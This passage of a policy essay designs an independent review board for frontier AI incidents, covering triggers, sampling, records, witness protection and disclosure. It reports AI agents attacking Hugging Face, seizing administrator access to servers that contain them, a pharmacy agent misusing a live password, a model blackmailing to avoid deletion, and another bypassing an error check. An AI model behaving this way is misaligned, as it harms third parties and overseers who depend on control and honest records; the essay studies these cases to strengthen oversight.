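METR had made its own proposal in July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would ask what the agents did, whether they tried to deceive people, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and which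 parts of training produced the behaviour. To answer these questions, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

GovAI's proposal is about what the law should require, while METR's is mostly about how to study a model. Neither list includes a direct question about why managers kept a test running. Arnold and Llerena do ask about the company, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before and whether it had secured its test environment. The design below combines GovAI's duties, METR's access and Arnold and Llerena's questions.

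### Which events start a review

Reports and investigations need different thresholds because a report takes hours and an investigation takes months. For reports, the law could adopt the US agencies' broad definitions of control incidents and near-misses and make reporting them compulsory. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting shouldn't depend on contested facts, such as whether a model deceived its developer, because officials need the report to establish those facts.

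For full investigations, actual harm depends too much on luck, potential harm invites argument, and crossed boundaries are too numerous. A workable compromise is a short list of observable events, any one of which starts a review:

- Someone dies or needs intensive care, and an agent's actions may have contributed.
- An agent, without instruction, uses a password or security flaw to change or control a live system outside the developer.
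- An agent gains administrator access to a system that contains, monitors or records agents.
- A copy of a frontier model leaves the developer's control.

The last three don't require injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), makes a similar case for acting before harm, citing the rule that countries must notify the World Health Organization of even one case of smallpox. They think early triggers make sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

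They also tried an eight-part test of their own on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Ten hand-picked cases can't establish how often the test fails, but they do show which kinds of incidents it handles badly. For example, millions of deepfake images looked moderate when assessed one at a time and severe only as a group.

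The board should therefore open a single review for events with the same cause. EU rules already require financial firms to group computer incidents this way. Grouping would also prevent the repetitive investigations that led England to abandon its serious-incident category. Grouping won't always work, because investigators may not know at first that two events share a cause.

Any fixed list will miss new kinds of failure, but leaving the definition until later is also risky. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Congress could put the list in the law, let the board add to it each year, and allow a few discretionary reviews.

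The design also works poorly for harms with no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the existence of such harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

### Who classifies, and how often someone checks

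The developer should report the facts, and the board should classify them. The form would contain questions with checkable answers, such as whether an agent used a password that nobody had given it. Victims, hospitals and employees could also report. The events that American hospitals missed and the readings that auditors in Gujarat reported are good reasons not to let a developer decide whether its own failure was serious.

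The board would still depend on the developer's description, and the Cruise case showed how much a description can omit. So the board should also check a random sample of reports below the threshold.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose developers file 400 reports a year and five cross the line. The board investigates those five and checks 5 per cent of the other 395, or about 20, for a total of 25 reviews. If one developer has described ten serious incidents so mildly that they fall below the line, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

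1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

Suppose also that a full review takes four people 12 weeks, a sampled check takes two people two weeks, and everyone works 48 weeks a year.

| Share sampled | Sampled checks | Total reviews | Chance of sampling at least one of the ten | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 25 | 40% | About 7 |
| 20% | 79 | 84 | 89% | About 12 |

Five more investigators would more than double the chance of sampling a misclassified incident, which seems well worth the money. But if investigators recognise only half of the misclassified incidents they sample, the chances of finding one fall to 22 and 65 per cent.

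The board should sample a fixed percentage of reports rather than a fixed number. If it always made 20 checks, a developer could halve each report's chance of being checked by filing 395 trivial reports. The board should also sample agent runs that nobody reported. Otherwise, as in the economic models, the scheme would increase the risk for developers that find failures but not for those that never look.

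Reading the logs is expensive but affordable. METR used about $400,000 of credits on the Hugging Face case. Five full reviews at that price would cost about $2 million. Even if all 84 reviews cost as much, the total would be about $34 million. OpenAI would spend that in ten weeks at the rate it reported for its own search of old records.

Skilled people are scarcer, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

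The least certain assumption is that only five events would meet the threshold. METR documented 44 incidents in a May report on four developers, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. If 30 separate events met the threshold, the board would need over 30 investigators, so a legislature should collect a year of reports before setting the budget.

### Who investigates and who pays

In Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Congress should create it by statute and give its members fixed terms, since the Cyber Safety Review Board had neither protection when the government dismissed its members.

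The board, not the developer, would choose the investigators and set the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several safeguards for auditors that would suit investigators too. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between the industry and auditing in either direction. It also calls for alternatives to having the audited company pay.

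A yearly levy on frontier developers would be one alternative. It should be based on something like the computing power used for training, so that reporting an incident doesn't increase the bill. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another tool, a deposit that developers get back in stages if they take part in good faith. The board could keep part of the deposit if a sampled check uncovered a serious misclassification. Donations could pay for a pilot, since METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments for work that includes investigating incidents, but a permanent board shouldn't depend on them.

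Strict independence rules could leave the board with nobody to hire. Many people who can reconstruct what 700 agents did have worked for a frontier developer, and some will want to return. It may be enough to bar investigators from cases involving a recent employer and to make them wait two years before joining a company they have investigated. Developers' engineers could explain their systems to the board but, as in aviation, would not take part in the analysis.

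### What developers must keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. In the pharmacy case, training that rewarded cutting costs regardless of the consequences would be a system factor. The live password would be a contextual factor. If the agent mistook the real supplier for a simulated one, that would be a cognitive error. Investigators need different records to test each explanation.

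| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Transcripts with the time of every action | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Copies of the files and tools it could reach | What it could see, and whether investigators can recreate the event |
| The exact model version, in a form that still runs | Whether it would do the same in other conditions |
| Training data and reward records | Whether training encouraged the behaviour |
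| Alerts, approvals and staff messages | Who knew about the danger, and what they decided |

The Hugging Face inquiry lacked several of these. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that held it. METR thinks tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out.

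Developers should send logs to a store that agents can't alter. METR argued in October that, as AI systems start covering up misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools for observing them as security-critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is too short a time for developers to keep records, because the Medicare break-in went undetected for up to 55 days. A rule requiring them to keep records for 180 days would leave a reasonable margin, and it would also require them to stop deleting records as soon as an event crosses the review threshold. Storage costs money, and logs can contain customers' private data, so the full period could apply to tests and training, with a shorter one for customer conversations.

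Preserving the model is harder, because a model that has attacked another company is risky to run. The board would need an isolated facility where investigators could run it safely, and until one exists, they won't be able to answer some questions.

### Misalignment or mistake

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The difference affects the remedy. If the pharmacy agent was confused, requiring a person to approve real cancellations might be enough, but an agent that knew what it was doing might look for a way around the approval.

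The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that looked less sinister after investigation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86 per cent of runs when threatened with deletion. Researchers then removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its goals, and the rate fell to 18 per cent. The instruction evidently explains much of the behaviour, but the remaining rate is still high.

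In another case, researchers asked a model called Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic error check to some software and save its work. The software already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions.

The researchers first reduced the number of errors, and the model cheated less, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. They then asked it what someone else should do in the same position. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task. Finally, they let it choose how closely a reviewer would look at its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review when it had cheated. They concluded that the model was lazy. They found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned, but admitted that their test could have missed misalignment.

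UK AISI uses similar comparisons. If clearer instructions stop a behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation. If the behaviour becomes more common when the AI's goals conflict with those of its operators, misalignment is more likely. For the pharmacy agent, investigators could add a notice that the supplier and hospitals are real. If the agent stops cancelling orders, it was probably confused. If it continues, they could test whether a tougher target for cutting waste makes it cancel more.

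These tests will sometimes fail because a model may realise it is being tested, several motives can produce the same action, and investigators can't replay a live website exactly as it was. Investigators should therefore state in their report how confident they are about the agent's motive. They should tell other developers to remove live passwords without waiting to establish that motive. The report should also cover the managers' decisions, which no experiment on the model will explain.

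### Interviews and lawsuits

Under this design, employees could not be sued, prosecuted or dismissed on the basis of what they tell investigators, unless they lied or destroyed evidence. Courts could still use logs, emails and contracts. They could also use the board's factual record, but not its conclusions about the cause, as in American aviation.

As with England's "safe space", confidentiality disadvantages the injured patient, who can't read the interviews. Her lawyer could use the published report to decide what to ask the same engineer under oath, but the engineer might be less forthcoming the second time.

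IAPS suggested protecting companies from liability arising from what they report. That goes too far, given the evidence that pollution rose where US states offered sweeping immunity. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower safe harbours that cover good-faith research and auditing without leaving a gap in liability. The case for protecting witnesses is stronger, because an engineer who speaks risks her career while much of the benefit goes to strangers.

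Nobody has measured how much more witnesses would say if their interviews were protected, so GovAI is right to propose a pilot. The board could protect interviews in a random half of its sampled checks, then count the important facts in each half that came up in interviews but were missing from the logs. With 79 checks a year, a large difference might be visible within a year or two.

### What the public can read

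The developer could ask for a redaction but, unlike in METR's review, the board would decide. It would allow redactions only for unrepaired security flaws, working passwords, personal data, help with building weapons, and trade secrets that readers don't need to understand the cause. Each redaction would come with a reason and, where possible, an expiry date, so that details of a flaw could be published once it was fixed.

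Brundage and colleagues propose giving company boards, executives and sometimes regulators the full version of an audit, and letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The review board could do the same and publish the developer's comments, so readers can see what the developer tried to change.

Sometimes the cause of a failure will be a trade secret. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. METR couldn't investigate this under its terms. If a board confirmed the explanation, other developers would need to know, but OpenAI might reasonably want to protect the details of its training. The board could publish the general finding without those details.

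Governments may want more secrecy than companies do. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like aviation and civilian nuclear power, and proposes mandatory reporting of threats to national security after deployment. A rule that applied only after deployment could miss an attack during internal testing, like the one on Hugging Face. Security agencies might also classify whole reviews. The law should at least require the board to disclose that a review exists, what triggered it and how many recommendations remain open. A board member with security clearance could check each year whether the rest still needs to be secret.

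### When the victim is abroad

A developer should notify the victim and the victim's national cyber agency directly, within 72 hours of linking its agent to a break-in. Under this rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare case by 15 August instead of on 10 September. The victim's government should also be able to send an investigator to join the review.

Sharing the evidence will take more work. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, while some US state laws restrict what officials can pass on. Developers may worry that a foreign government will use a report to help its own companies or hackers. The board could immediately send the facts needed to repair the damage, but share the model's details only with governments that have agreed to protect them.

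### Who must answer

The developer under investigation would have 90 days to say publicly whether it accepts each recommendation, prefers another fix or refuses, and why. The other frontier developers would have to say whether they had looked for the same fault and what they found. A year later, the board would check the developers' answers against their systems.

The duty on other developers matters most for learning across the industry, because the firm that had a failure tends to be the one that makes voluntary fixes. The board might draw a general rule from one unusual case, so a developer should be free to refuse a recommendation if it can show that its systems don't have the problem. The board couldn't order changes, and the history of ADS-B In shows that a recipient can refuse good advice for decades. Regulators would have to make the most important recommendations binding.

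### Two cases under the design

In the pharmacy case, the patient's stay in intensive care triggers a review. The hospital reports her injury, the developer reports that its agent used a real password, and the board connects the two reports. Log deletion stops that day, so the logs that would have been deleted after 30 days are kept.

Within two weeks, the board warns the other four developers that a shared template may contain live passwords, and requires them to search their systems and reply. Meanwhile, investigators rerun the agent with and without the notice that the hospitals are real. The engineer tells them in a protected interview that a manager postponed the scanning tool. The patient's lawyers can't use the interview, but they can obtain the manager's email. The full report might take nine months, but the most urgent lesson will have been public for most of that time.

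The near miss really happened. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found an administrator-level compromise on the server that supplied the company's agents with software. METR reports that OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the server the next day, which erased all the messages that agents had left there.

Under this design, the administrator access would have triggered a review because the server was part of the agents' containment. OpenAI would have had to copy the server before replacing it. Someone reading the copy might have noticed that the agents were cooperating, which the leaders of the response had not understood.

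The board would almost certainly have been too slow to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, because OpenAI's report would not have been due until 8 July, a day after OpenAI restarted its tests. A simple additional rule might have helped. Before a company restarted a test that had caused a reviewable event, a named executive would have to confirm that somebody had examined the preserved records. Even then, a tired engineer could have skimmed thousands of odd file names and seen nothing alarming.

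### Three rivals

The alternatives are cheaper or easier to set up, and each does something better than this design.

| Event in 2026 | Threshold review | Confidential reporting only | Discretionary board | Liability without inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server compromise, 5 July | Full review | Private report | Review if the board hears of it and chooses to act | Probably no lawsuit, with no known victim |
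| Attack on Hugging Face | Full review | Private report, though the victim can still go public | Very likely a review | Possible lawsuit |
| Medicare break-in | Report, prompt notice to Australia, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance of a check | Private report | Possible review | Possible claim once Australia knows |

Confidential reporting would probably produce the most candour about small failures. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, emphasises getting timely, usable information to the right people, which doesn't always require publication. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine safety-critical industries, discusses voluntary channels as well as mandatory thresholds. But outsiders can't tell whether a confidential system works, and the American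 programme that shielded hospitals' information fell short in spreading lessons nationally. Confidentiality therefore makes sense only for failures below the review threshold, where the board could keep individual reports private and publish only patterns and counts.

A discretionary board can pick the most instructive cases. It could investigate the Medicare break-in, which this design leaves to chance because the agent took data but, as far as anyone knows, didn't change or control the system. It could also skip the tenth incident of a familiar kind. But it can skip an embarrassing case just as easily, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with SolarWinds despite a presidential order. If its members were independent and well funded, a discretionary board might do nearly as well as a mandatory one. A mandatory list would still require reviews in the years when they weren't.

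Liability relies on courts, which already exist and can compel evidence and compensate victims, which a review board can't do. The prospect of damages also gives a developer a reason to prevent accidents, even those it would never have reported. But most near misses have no plaintiff, cases can take years, and a settlement may keep the evidence private. A company that expects a lawsuit also has reason to say as little as possible. Lawsuits can continue alongside a review, so the choice is whether to add an inquiry. For a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, spending a few million dollars on an inquiry seems reasonable if it leads even one other developer to fix the same fault.
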